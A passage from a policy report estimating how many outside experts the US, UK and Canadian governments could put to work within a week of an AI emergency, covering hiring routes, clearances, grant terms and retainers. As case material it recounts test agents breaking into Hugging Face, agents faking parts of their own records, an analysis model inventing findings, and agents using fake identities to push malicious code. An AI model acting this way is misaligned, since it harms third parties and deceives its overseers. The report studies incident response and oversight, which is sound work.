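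The biggest difference is probably who holds the evidence. Thousands of doctors saw COVID-19 patients, and researchers could learn from public data and from other countries. Modellers still waited months for detailed British records, even though the public bodies that held them were trying to help. The logs and weights of the hospital model might belong to a single company, which could have commercial and legal reasons to say as little as possible.

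Manufacturers sponsored the vaccine trials of their own products, but an outside safety board could see the results while they were still hidden from almost everyone else. Manufacturers had a strong reason to accept this, since they could not sell a vaccine without a regulator's permission. An AI developer whose model is already in use has less to gain from giving outsiders access, unless a law or contract requires it.

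Something similar to the cancellation of Hayward's survey is also likely in an AI emergency. Many AI researchers use commercial models to write code and analyse results. If ministers ordered the faulty model switched off, a response team that relied on it would lose some of its tools during the investigation, so it would need another model ready.

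## Who was called in during the AI incidents of 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out long tasks on its own. OpenAI had given these agents exercises from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and about 700 of them joined the attack. As in the Friday case, models had done something their developer did not intend, and people urgently needed to know why.

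The outsiders who studied the agents' behaviour came from METR and Redwood Research, which both belong to the NIST AI Consortium. But OpenAI invited them, and they started work 18 days after the attack began.

### From the attack to the first outside finding

The agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. The company announced the breach on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company had hired outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement.

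OpenAI took longer to realise that it was involved. According to its *Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach affected its own data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's research systems. On 20 July, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies compared their evidence and found that it matched. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the FBI heard about the breach before OpenAI noticed what its agents were doing.

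There had been earlier signs. On 27 June, an alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using a company server to exchange messages, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken control of that server. They shut it down and made some repairs, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not see the significance of the agents' messages at the time. A surge pool could not have helped then, because nobody had declared an emergency.

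Once OpenAI understood the problem, it brought in CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, as well as METR and Redwood. CrowdStrike was engaged to assist OpenAI's lawyers, and from the early days of the response it helped check what the agents had done on each network. METR and Redwood studied how the agents reasoned and worked together. OpenAI (2026) announced their role on 29 July in an update to its public statement.

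*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) includes an unusually full timeline of the investigation. The table counts days from 11 July, when the break-in at Hugging Face began.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the breach to its own agents | 9 |
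| 29 July | METR and Redwood agree terms with OpenAI and start work | 18 |
| 1 August | They give OpenAI a first draft | 21 |
| 7 August | They give OpenAI a second, much longer draft | 27 |
| 19 August | They give OpenAI a third draft, using nearly complete data | 39 |
| 26 August | They publish, on the same day as OpenAI | 46 |

The experts started work at 6.30 p.m. on the day OpenAI agreed to let them in. They submitted their first draft about 72 hours later, on the evening of 1 August, which is the same amount of time ministers allow in the Friday case. In the draft, they told OpenAI that they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete their data was and had received much of it late on the last day.

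These specialists worked on the company's premises with its cooperation. A team with less access would probably have had even less to tell ministers by Monday evening. But ministers might not need a full explanation to decide whether to switch a model off. OpenAI had stopped the ExploitGym evaluations by 20 July and shut down the model mainly responsible by 25 July, before the investigators arrived.

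### What three investigators could see

The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR and Ryan Greenblatt, who worked under a contract with METR and, according to Wijk and colleagues, is Redwood's chief scientist. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, instead of the planned two days. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

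They began with about 80 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and how it reasoned, and had about 280 by the end of the first visit. On the second visit, they tested whether that was enough by taking a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent one another. Fifteen were about the Hugging Face attack, and they could trace only three of those to an agent in their data. OpenAI ran a larger check and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity.

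It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators could trace 93 to the exact point where an agent wrote them. They learned only from this larger set that some agents had successfully faked small parts of their own records. A team that left after the second visit would have missed this and trusted the records too much.

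The investigators could not question the model behind about 95 per cent of the attacking agents because OpenAI had closed off access to it. They also could not search the company's systems themselves, so they had to request data and rely on OpenAI staff to collect it. They did speak at some length to nine OpenAI researchers.

The three investigators could not read all 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This made it possible to do the work in days. But Sol also powered the other 5 per cent or so of the attackers, so the investigators were relying on a model that was itself involved. They found that it often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One analysis agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators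 did not catch Sol lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had.

Even this help depended on OpenAI making exceptions for the team. It removed cybersecurity safety filters that were interfering with the analysis, and eventually raised the team's processing limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) per minute. An emergency team planning to use a commercial model in the same way would need someone at the developer who could make such changes on a weekend.

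The investigation offers some support for having a surge pool. The team ran 12 searches across all the transcripts, each for a different kind of behaviour, but had little time to read the results of three of them. Those three covered large joint projects, the way agents organised themselves into teams, and attempts to evade security checks. A few more experts could have started reading those results at once. But they would have been useful only after OpenAI had opened its records, and the most complete records did not arrive until 15 August.

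### Did the consortium help bring them in?

OpenAI is also a consortium member, METR had its own agreement with US CAISI, and Redwood's head advises UK AISI's Alignment Project. If institute ties can bring a developer and its investigators together, one might expect to see that here.

But the public accounts describe a private arrangement. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to do the analysis, and the investigators describe an agreement with the company. NIST did not expect the consortium's activities to resume properly until August. The three organisations' shared membership may still have helped a little, for example if their staff had met through the consortium.

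METR's reputation and its relations with developers are a more likely explanation. Wijk and colleagues write that METR's work relies on strong working relationships with AI companies. METR had also thought about how to run this kind of investigation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results. On 28 July, a day before the agreement, METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents, and six of the seven questions OpenAI agreed to were close to questions in the proposal.

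METR published its proposal after the attack, but the proposal still gave the two sides a written list to start from when they discussed what the investigation should cover. Britain's dormant pandemic studies saved time in a loosely similar way, although in that case researchers had settled the questions before the patients arrived.

### What the governments did

Before July, American officials' plans for AI incidents were at an early stage. In May, *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from NIST and US CAISI, was still "sketching the problem space" (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). The slides repeated the AI Action Plan's goal of adding AI to the government's existing methods of incident response, with NIST working alongside the AI and cybersecurity industries.

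At the Black Hat security conference in August, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross described a looser approach, saying that a "network of connections" should adapt to a breach and try to fix it as quickly as possible (CyberScoop, 2026). Like any latent pool of experts, such a network doesn't specify who must respond when called.

Members of Congress acted as overseers. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI on 31 July to ask for a briefing, during the METR team's first visit. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in September and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". Both efforts could help clarify who was responsible, but they came too late to help contain the attack.

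In the spring of 2026, the government was preparing for cyberattacks that models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview might make possible. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) describes Washington scrambling to assemble a response from several agencies. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would normally help banks and utilities prepare, but it had lost staff and influence, and former officials and industry leaders feared that it could no longer do the job.

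Much of the visible effort went into connecting parts of the government. By May, TRAINS, US CAISI's taskforce for national-security testing, covered more than 10 federal agencies, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), which notes that NIST is its only source for the figure. Tech Jacks Solutions also mentions updated agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave the government access to models before release. In this case the government could get the model and had people with clearances to test it, so it had less need to call on outsiders.

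The US government wanted more staff, or at least others thought it should have them. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide for people considering such work, puts the White House at the centre of the response to AI security risks and mentions a newly launched AI Rapid Response Fellowship. A fellowship that recruits people for government work is much closer to what an emergency requires than membership of a research consortium, although selecting and placing fellows also takes time.

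UK AISI examined an incident of its own that summer. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reports that agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models took unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the institute's 122 test runs (about 8 per cent). The institute identified 19 separate cases. In the worst, an agent invented online identities and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real harm.

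The institute ran these tests itself, so it could investigate without asking a developer for permission. It could count the runs, list the cases and publish the results. The incident is therefore a good test of whether its staff can examine misbehaving agents. We can learn little from it about whether the institute could call up grantees, because an institute of its size may have needed little help with 122 runs.

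Officials may also have consulted outsiders privately in any of these cases. A UK AISI scientist could phone a grant holder for advice without either of them mentioning it in public, and people with security clearances might not be allowed to. American work has also become harder to follow. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the White House moved CAISI's evaluations into a classified process in June. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), a Senate letter sent that month, argued that open findings help the whole research community. Open findings also help outsiders see whom CAISI works with. If public accounts of an incident don't mention a consortium member or grantee, that is therefore only weak evidence that nobody called one.

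### Who controlled the evidence

METR and Redwood could investigate because OpenAI let them, and it set many of the limits. OpenAI asked for an account of events from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts it provided were from 7 July onwards. The agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation, and the agents' attack on its own systems, which continued until 19 July. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. The private version had more than 100 direct quotes from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version.

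Wijk and colleagues defend the result, writing that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions except where the report indicates it. They say the company shared over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions during a very busy period. It also kept inviting them back when they pointed out gaps. A company that wanted a whitewash could have stopped inviting them after the first visit, when they had too little data to be sure of anything.

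They also acknowledge feeling pressure not to be too harsh, because other developers might then not invite outsiders in after the next incident. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings. An investigator with a legal right to a company's records would not depend on its goodwill to see them, as this group does.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation* wanted developers to give neutral investigators full editorial control and the kind of access the National Transportation Safety Board has after an air crash. The commenter thought the law should require this for sufficiently serious incidents if companies would not do it voluntarily. METR wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and study their training data. The work at OpenAI included neither.

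The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* that the attack probably fell below the thresholds in current reporting laws, which require little more than a summary anyway. Policymakers therefore depended on what the companies chose to disclose. Eight months before the attack, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) had warned that voluntary sharing between AI laboratories and the government would probably prove inadequate as the companies had more to lose from openness.

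If NIST had decided on 20 July to send three consortium members to OpenAI, it would have known whom to ask, and Greenblatt or Wijk might have agreed the same day. But their membership would not have given them access to the company. The government would have needed OpenAI's consent unless the FBI obtained the records as part of a criminal investigation, and OpenAI took until 29 July to agree terms even with investigators it had chosen itself.

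## How many of these people could start work within a week?

A government facing the Friday case would want far more people than the three investigators OpenAI let in, and would want them sooner. There seems to be no published estimate of how many it could get, but multiplying a few numbers gives a rough one and shows which changes would help most.

### A worked example

The people who could start within a week are the outsiders whom an institute can name, who have the skill the emergency requires, who are willing to come, and whose employers will release them. The government must also be able to engage them lawfully and give them the access they need within that week.

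NIST has put the consortium's size at more than 280 organisations. If 280 organisations each named two people, NIST would have 560 names. The percentages that follow are illustrative. If 15 per cent of those people had the right skill, 84 would be left, and if half of those were willing, 42 would be left. If employers released 40 per cent of them, about 17 would remain. If the government could get 30 per cent of those to work in time, it would have five people.

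Because the steps multiply, doubling any one figure doubles the result.

| Change to the example | People at work within a week |
|---|---|
| None | 5 |
| The consortium has twice as many members | 10 |
| 90 per cent are willing, up from 50 | 9 |
| Employers release 80 per cent, up from 40 | 10 |
| The government can engage 90 per cent in time, up from 30 | 15 |
| Employers release 80 per cent and the government can engage 90 per cent | 30 |

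An advance agreement could raise the share of the 560 people able to start within a week from 30 to 90 per cent. Officials would settle pay, legal status and access before an emergency, so only the occasional lapsed clearance or expired badge would delay anyone.

Doubling the membership would mean recruiting another 280 organisations, and even then the figure of 10 is probably too high. METR, Apollo Research, Redwood Research and the largest American developers already belong, so a smaller share of the newcomers would probably have the right skill. NIST could also reach 15 people by choosing members so that 45 per cent of the named people had the skill, but that would be a strange way for a standards body to choose its members.

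### After an expert says yes

Most of the evidence on delays caused by the government is American and comes from O'Brien and colleagues. They identified three federal hiring routes as best suited to an emergency: borrowing staff from other institutions under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, appointing experts and consultants, and filling posts under Schedule A, a set of exemptions from competitive hiring. Even these routinely take three to six months, so someone an agency starts hiring in the usual way on Friday adds nothing to a one-week estimate.

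Several routine steps cause the delays. An agency that borrows a researcher must negotiate an agreement with her employer. If it appoints her as an expert instead, it must check that she will not do work that its regular employees already do. That rule is awkward for US CAISI, which in a crisis would mostly want more people to do the same evaluations as its employees. Getting a new arrival a badge, a computer and accounts also normally takes a few weeks.

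Some exceptions are faster. One part of Schedule A lets an agency with a "critical hiring need" appoint someone for 30 days and extend the appointment once by another 30. O'Brien and colleagues think this could conceivably work within days or a couple of weeks, and the newcomer can do the same work as regular staff. An agency can also skip open competition for a contract when the need is urgent and compelling. It can order new work under a suitable existing contract, but that usually takes weeks and sometimes up to two months. Redirecting people who are already working under a contract is probably the only contracting route that would reliably take a week or less.

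The borrowing route excludes for-profit companies, including public benefit corporations such as Anthropic, and independent researchers. About 45 of the roughly 225 entries on NIST's first member list, from February 2024, are organisations that build large AI models, specialise in testing or securing them, or have research groups known for such work. This count is a judgement based on what the organisations do, and another reader might get 35 or 60. Roughly half of the 45 are companies. If the 84 skilled people in the example were spread evenly across such organisations, an agency could borrow only about 40 of them.

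For those 40, the advantage of this route is that their employers can go on paying them. But the lending institution can end the arrangement at any time. It might sign an agreement a year in advance and then decide, on the Friday night, that it needs to keep its expert.

Clearances matter only when the work involves classified material, as with the military monitoring system, but then they can reduce the estimate to almost nothing. Non-citizens, who generally cannot get a clearance, received 59 per cent of the AI doctorates that American institutions awarded in 2022, according to a White House report that O'Brien and colleagues cite. If the 84 skilled people had the same mix, 34 would be citizens. The number is probably higher at small non-profits, which are less able to sponsor visas. However, a Secret clearance usually takes several months, and a Top Secret clearance with access to compartmented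 intelligence takes at least six, so only people who already had a clearance could start within the week.

Even people who already hold a clearance might have to wait. Agencies are supposed to accept one another's clearances, but a transfer can take weeks or months. Interim clearances save several months, though some agencies restrict them so heavily that the holder can do little useful work.

Conflicts of interest rule out another group. Federal ethics rules count shares in an employer as a financial interest from the day a person receives them, even if she can't sell them yet. An agency can make her a Special Government Employee, a status for people expected to serve no more than 130 days a year, which loosens the rules and lets her keep her outside salary. But criminal law still bars her from working on a matter that would directly and predictably affect her own finances or her employer's,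 unless she gets a waiver.

A Google engineer with this status could not normally help the government decide whether to switch off a Google model. If the model came from a competitor, lawyers would have to ask whether a shutdown would benefit Google. About 18 of the 45 relevant organisations on NIST's first list develop large models, and leaving out their staff would cut the 84 skilled people to about 50. The rules for individuals mostly don't apply to contractors' employees, but a contracting company must still not use the work to gain an unfair advantage in winning later contracts.

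These reductions overlap, so multiplying them together would be wrong. All of them would apply to a foreign researcher at Anthropic who owns shares in the company, but the estimate should exclude her only once.

### A range for the consortium

Evidence can now replace some of the assumed figures in the worked example, but others remain guesses. The table estimates how many people the American government could get from the consortium for hands-on work that does not require a clearance.

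| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| People whom NIST can name | 190 | 380 | 760 |
| Have the right skill | 10% | 15% | 20% |
| Are willing to come | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Have an employer who releases them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Can start, with access, within a week | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| **People at work** | **0** | **1** | **About 20** |

The first row uses the 190 entries on NIST's October 2026 list instead of the old figure of 280, with an assumed one, two or four named people per entry. NIST does not publish how many people members have named.

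The skill figures start from the share of organisations on the first list that do relevant work, which is one fifth. The share of people who do such work is probably lower, because a company that builds models may have sent someone from its policy team. When NIST invited members in 2023, it asked for expertise in subjects including measurement, responsible AI and how people and AI systems work together. Only some people with this expertise could trace a fault in a model.

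There is no good figure for the share of AI experts who would be willing to help, and the British modelling appeal of 2020 does not provide one. METR and Redwood agreed to help OpenAI in July, but two organisations are too few to estimate a percentage from, and their invitation was unusually interesting.

The evidence on employers comes mainly from interviews. One expert told O'Brien and colleagues that academics can struggle to get leave for government service even in ordinary times with plenty of notice. It also seems very unlikely that a university would give leave to much of its AI faculty at once.

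Estimates of the share who could start within a week range from 1 to 30 per cent, which makes this by far the most uncertain step. The estimate is 1 per cent if the government uses its normal hiring routes, because almost nobody would get through them in time, and 30 per cent if it finds a fast legal route and the developer opens its systems promptly. The middle figure of 10 per cent is a guess, and it may be too high, since even OpenAI's private arrangement with METR took nine days.

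Twenty people could start within a week only if every figure were at the favourable end, which is unlikely. The most likely result is between zero and five people, compared with 45 places in the Friday case.

The American figures don't show how fast the British or Canadian government could hire and clear people, so an estimate for either country has to stop before that step. Davidson counts more than 55 experts in the Canadian programme's first year, but many of them work on social and legal questions. Across all four rounds of grants, at most 25 project leaders and postdoctoral researchers work on finding faults in models or their data. If half were willing and their universities released 60 per cent of those, seven or eight would be available to hire. The 60 per cent is higher than the American figure because universities would have no faulty product of their own to investigate.

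Britain's two published lists of grantees cover 80 projects, four of which CIFAR pays for. If the other 76 have two people each, 15 per cent of those people are suitably skilled, and the same assumptions about willingness and release hold, Britain would have about seven people. Some live abroad, and many of the grants have probably ended. The government would still have to engage these seven and get them access. It would have six people if it managed this for nine in ten, and probably one or none if it managed it for one in ten.

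### Why the shares are not independent

Multiplying the shares assumes that they are unrelated. Suppose 50 out of 100 skilled people are willing to help and employers would release 40 of the 100. If willingness and release are unrelated, 20 people are both willing and free to come. If employers release only willing people, the number could be 40. If they keep the willing people because they need them most, it could be zero.

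An emergency at a large developer would probably reduce the number to below 20, because the most skilled people on a list are concentrated in organisations that would be busy responding to it. The developer would keep its own researchers for its internal investigation. Companies that had built products on the model would be answering their customers, cloud providers would be checking their own systems, and rival developers would be testing their models for the same flaw.

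One company's incident in the summer of 2026 kept the investigators from METR and Redwood busy for four weeks. If a second model had failed in that time, officials who phoned the obvious experts would have found three of them already busy.

Suppose that, in the worked example, employers would release 40 per cent of people across the whole list but only 20 per cent of those with the right skill. The result then falls from five people to two or three, although the list's overall averages stay the same.

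The average can also hide how unreliable the supply is. The worked example's 30 per cent for starting in time might mean that three in ten experts get through the formalities in every emergency. If each person's chances are independent of the others', the chance that none of the 84 skilled people turns up is then less than 1 per cent. But the 30 per cent might also mean that a government lawyer finds a way to admit everybody in three emergencies out of ten, and nobody gets in during the other seven. The average is still five people, but in any one emergency the government has a 30 per cent chance of getting about 17 and a 70 per cent chance of getting none.

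Most of the obstacles tend to block either every outside expert or none. All of them would be stopped if the developer refused to open its logs, or if a ruling found that an agency had no legal basis for the work. Adding more names to the list gives little protection against either.

### The same names on several lists

If several governments each made an estimate like this, they would also count some of the same people. An outsider cannot match the lists person by person, because NIST names organisations while the grant announcements mostly name researchers. But an outsider can check whether the organisations named in a British announcement are also on NIST's list of February 2024.

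The AI Security Institute's announcement of the Alignment Project awards names 15 outside backers, four of which (Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI) are on NIST's list. The announcement also describes three projects, whose leaders come from LawZero, Yale, MIT and Stanford. MIT is on the list only through its Lincoln Laboratory, which does defence research. Stanford was on it but has since dropped off. None of the seven British organisations whose Systemic grants best fit particular emergencies is on the list. Six of these 26 organisations have therefore been on the list, and five still are.

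The American and Canadian lists have less in common. NIST's first list has no Canadian university and only one well-known Canadian AI company, Cohere, which also has an agreement with the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Two American universities on the list, Cornell and Johns Hopkins, have people on CIFAR's projects. The four Alignment Project grants that CIFAR pays for belong to both the Canadian and British programmes, so the 104 published awards under the Canadian programme and the two British schemes cover only 100 projects.

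The same organisation can appear on both lists through different people. Stanford's representatives in the consortium, for example, may never have met its physicists who study optimisers. On this evidence, most grantees are tied to only one of the three governments, and the overlap is greatest among funders and senior advisers.

Overlap between the three governments' call lists is a problem because officials would first call senior people such as Yoshua Bengio and the Alignment Project's other advisers. If each government put the same five experts at the top of its list, those 15 entries would cover only five people.

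Counting projects can also overstate the number of people within a single scheme. *MSE faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, from Stanford's management science and engineering department, lists Ben Van Roy on two of the 60 projects. He leads one on how training can produce a dangerous model and works with John Duchi and Ramesh Johari on another about learning people's real preferences. Including the physicists' grant, Stanford has at least three of the 60 projects, so one cautious university lawyer could delay all three teams.

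AI companies may also want help from some of these people. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Apollo Research among 11 recipients of more than $5 million. Apollo is building monitors that detect AI agents scheming against their users, which would be very useful in an incident like July's. The Forum is an association of AI developers, so in an emergency Apollo might get requests from them as well as from NIST.

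### Would a telephone call be enough?

It is fair to object that this section counts the wrong thing, because officials can question an expert without hiring her. An hour with the right person may be more useful than a larger group still waiting for access. The investigation at OpenAI, which three people carried out with the help of AI agents, partly supports this. In the hospital case, someone who had seen a similar fault might tell officials in ten minutes where to look first.

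The estimate is much higher for advice of this kind. The middle column of the range starts with 380 named people, of whom 57 have the right skill. Suppose that 80 per cent of the 57 would take a call at the weekend, that 90 per cent of those have employers who would not mind, and that 90 per cent of those remaining face no legal problem. These percentages are guesses too, but they give about 37 advisers from a list that supplies one person for hands-on work.

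US federal agencies generally may not accept volunteer services, but O'Brien and colleagues note an exception for emergencies that involve protecting life or property. An hour's conversation with an expert is unlikely to cause legal problems, and a fault in a hospital model might well fall under the exception. An agency that wanted two weeks of unpaid testing for a less dangerous fault would need another legal basis.

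How much outsiders can help by giving advice depends on the job. For each of the five jobs in the Friday case, the table separates what an outsider could do by telephone, or with a model that anyone can use, from what requires special access.

| Job | Without special access | With special access |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | Suggest questions and try them on the public version | Run the exact version and settings that the hospitals use |
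| Read the developer's logs | Suggest what to search for | Read them and check that they are complete |
| Compare the model with its last version | Design a test to run on both | Run it on the old version, if the developer has withdrawn it, and compare the weights |
| Look for tampering in the training data | Explain the usual signs | Search the data |
| Check whether other models share the flaw | Test any model on public sale | Test unreleased or classified models |

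Outsiders could do most of the last job, which accounts for nine of the 45 places, from their own offices. They could also start trying to reproduce the fault. But they could not examine the logs, weights and training data without access, and an adviser on the telephone knows only what the official tells her. She could have suggested the check that showed METR and Redwood how incomplete their transcripts were, but somebody with access would still have had to run it.

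Classified work restricts advice even more. An official cannot tell an uncleared professor enough about a secret military system to get a useful diagnosis. He could ask her in general terms how a model's weights drift when it learns from live data, and her answer might help, but he would have to judge for himself whether it fits the evidence.

Advisers are most useful when someone inside can act on their suggestions. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let US government evaluators test their models before and after release. The developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, and the agreements allow staff from several agencies to test models in classified settings. If one of these companies had built the hospital model, an outside expert could propose a test at nine in the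 evening and a government evaluator could run it that night. But the right to test a model may not include the right to read its logs or search its training data.

This arrangement also limits how many advisers are worth calling. Someone with access has to spend time understanding each suggestion, running the test and reporting back. US CAISI's 20 or so staff could probably keep up with five good advisers over a weekend, but not with 37.

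## What would turn these ties into a dependable reserve?

To have people at work on Saturday in the Friday case, a government has to settle as many of the six conditions as it can beforehand. A longer list of advisers would not fill the 45 places. The government can prepare in stages. It could keep a register of experts, write call-up terms into existing agreements, pay people to stay available, rehearse with them, or build a standing reserve that does all of this.

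The table rates each option on its own, from the cheapest to the most demanding. The ratings are judgements.

| Option | Known by name | Right skill | Agreed to respond | Released by employer | Lawful engagement and access | Practised with the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Call-up terms | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Paid retainers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
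| Joint exercises | Yes | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Standing reserve | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

Even a standing reserve only partly solves the problem of engaging experts and getting them access. A government can arrange an expert's pay and clearance years ahead, but the developer of the faulty model may still refuse to share its logs.

### A register of skills and contacts

O'Brien and colleagues would begin with the government's own staff. They want each agency to record the skills and clearances of its AI security experts, including people who combine AI with cybersecurity or biology. If the duty officer knows about her, an engineer at a national laboratory who already has a badge and a clearance could start work sooner than almost any professor.

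A register of outsiders could use the same categories. For the hospital model, the duty officer would want to see which experts work on corrupted training data, who at their employers can release them, whether they own shares in a developer, and whether another government also has them on its list. Someone who knows the field has to write the entries, because "machine learning" is too vague a description to be much use. O'Brien and colleagues want Congress to fund recruiters with relevant expertise, and those recruiters could also write the entries.

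If a fifth of the people on a register change jobs each year and nobody updates it, only about half the entries will still be right after three years. Regular phone calls would help keep it current. Calling 300 people twice a year, for 15 minutes each, takes 150 hours, or about a month of one person's time. The caller could also ask whether the expert would be free to start the next morning. Answers given when there is no emergency would probably be too optimistic, but they would be better than a guess.

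A register does not commit anyone to anything. It mainly saves officials hours of searching for the right person, so it helps most when they only need advice by telephone.

### Call-up terms in CRADAs and grants

The next step is to ask some of these people, and their employers, to agree in advance to help. NIST could attach a page to a member's CRADA, listing two emergency specialists and how quickly they would answer a call. They would then not have to wait for an amendment, though any pay would still require a separate contract.

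Grants are easier to adapt because the funder already pays the researcher's employer. Suppose a British university is about to sign a two-year grant with DSIT for research on corrupted training data. The university, the lead researcher and UK AISI add the terms below. The figures are invented.

| Subject | Term |
|---|---|
| People | The lead researcher and a named deputy, whom UK AISI calls if she declines |
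| Trigger | UK AISI's director declares an AI emergency in writing |
| Notice | An answer within two hours, and a start within 12 |
| Days of service | Up to ten a year each, including one day of practice, with at most five in a row |
| Pay | £1,000 a day to the university, on top of the grant |
| Cover for other duties | £400 a day for someone to take over teaching and supervision, and two extra days on the project's deadline for each day served |
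| Right to refuse | Either person may decline any call without giving a reason, and the people who award grants never learn of it |
| Liability | DSIT bears the cost of honest mistakes in emergency advice |

At 8 p.m. on the Friday, an official phones the lead researcher, who declines because she is at a family wedding. Her deputy accepts at 9.15 and starts at 8 a.m. on Saturday, with 60 hours left before the ministers' deadline. The university agreed to release him when it signed the grant, so nobody needs a dean's approval over the weekend. He works until Wednesday, which costs DSIT £7,000 and extends the grant project's deadline by ten days.

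The right to refuse makes the arrangement less certain, but naming a deputy makes up for much of that. If the expert and the deputy each have a 60 per cent chance of accepting, and their answers are independent, the grant will supply at least one of them in 84 emergencies out of 100. The chance is lower if they go to the same conferences, because both may then be away at once.

If 15 per cent of grantees have the right skill for the hospital fault, Britain's current grants might include about 23 such people. If 22 of them formed 11 pairs and every pair signed the terms, UK AISI could expect about nine people to accept a call. Without the terms, about seven would probably be willing and free, and Britain might get only one of them working in time. A year with one practice day for all 22 and one five-day emergency for nine would cost about £94,000, or about 0.35 per cent of the Alignment Project's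 £27 million.

The terms would not bind the developer or give anyone a security clearance, so some of the nine might still not have the logs on Saturday.

### Paid retainers

A retainer is a regular payment for being available. Because the expert gets the money whether or not an emergency happens, the government can reasonably expect her to come unless she is ill or has a conflict of interest.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest several ways to use contracts to make these ties more dependable. Agencies could add crisis clauses to future contracts with organisations that have the right staff, or use "zero-hour" arrangements to keep experts on retainer who can be called on quickly. They could also sign contracts that set terms with several companies now but leave the amount of work open until an agency places an order. Such contracts can provide people who already hold clearances, but they take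 a long time to set up, so an agency has to start well before the crisis.

There seems to be no public price for an AI expert's retainer. At an assumed $20,000 a year each, 60 people would cost $1.2 million, or 12 per cent of the $10 million that Congress gives US CAISI. The Department of War could easily afford that, but CAISI, with 20 or so staff, might reasonably prefer to spend the money on a few more permanent evaluators.

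Paying experts a retainer also does not guarantee that they will put the government first. Developers can retain the same specialists and can pay more. CrowdStrike was assisting OpenAI's lawyers after the July attack, so it would have been a poor choice for an independent government inquiry into the same event. A government retainer should require experts to disclose any similar agreement with a developer and state which client they would help first.

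O'Brien and colleagues do not expect contracts to fill every gap. A professor who works alone may not want to become a government contractor, and a company may assign whoever is free instead of the person the agency wanted. Retained experts may also never have met.

### Joint exercises

In a useful exercise for the Friday case, the organisers would plant a fault in a small model, give the team incomplete logs, and have someone playing a minister demand a recommendation on the third day. The METR and Redwood investigators checked for gaps in the records only on their second visit, but a team that had practised with missing records would probably do so on the first morning.

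The organisers should test the paperwork as well. A rehearsal is a much better time than an emergency to learn that a participant's account does not work or that her university's lawyer objects to the confidentiality terms. A two-day exercise for 45 people would cost £126,000 at the rates in the grant example, plus the organisers' time and the computing.

In the United States, an amendment proposed in June 2026 and published by the House Rules Committee (2026) would require classified and unclassified exercises on the acute national security risks and crises that advanced AI could cause. Such exercises can teach officials a great deal, but they help with surge capacity only if the outside experts take part.

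Ideally, the developers should take part too. In a June memorandum on AI and national security, President Trump told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These could include joint red-teaming exercises and help with vetting staff. An outside expert who had met a developer's engineers at a joint exercise would know whom to ask for the logs, but would still have no obligation to turn up in a real emergency.

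### The AI National Security Strategic Reserve

The same document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), contains the American government's first step towards a standing reserve of AI experts. Trump signed it on 5 June. One sentence requires the director of the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve within 120 days.

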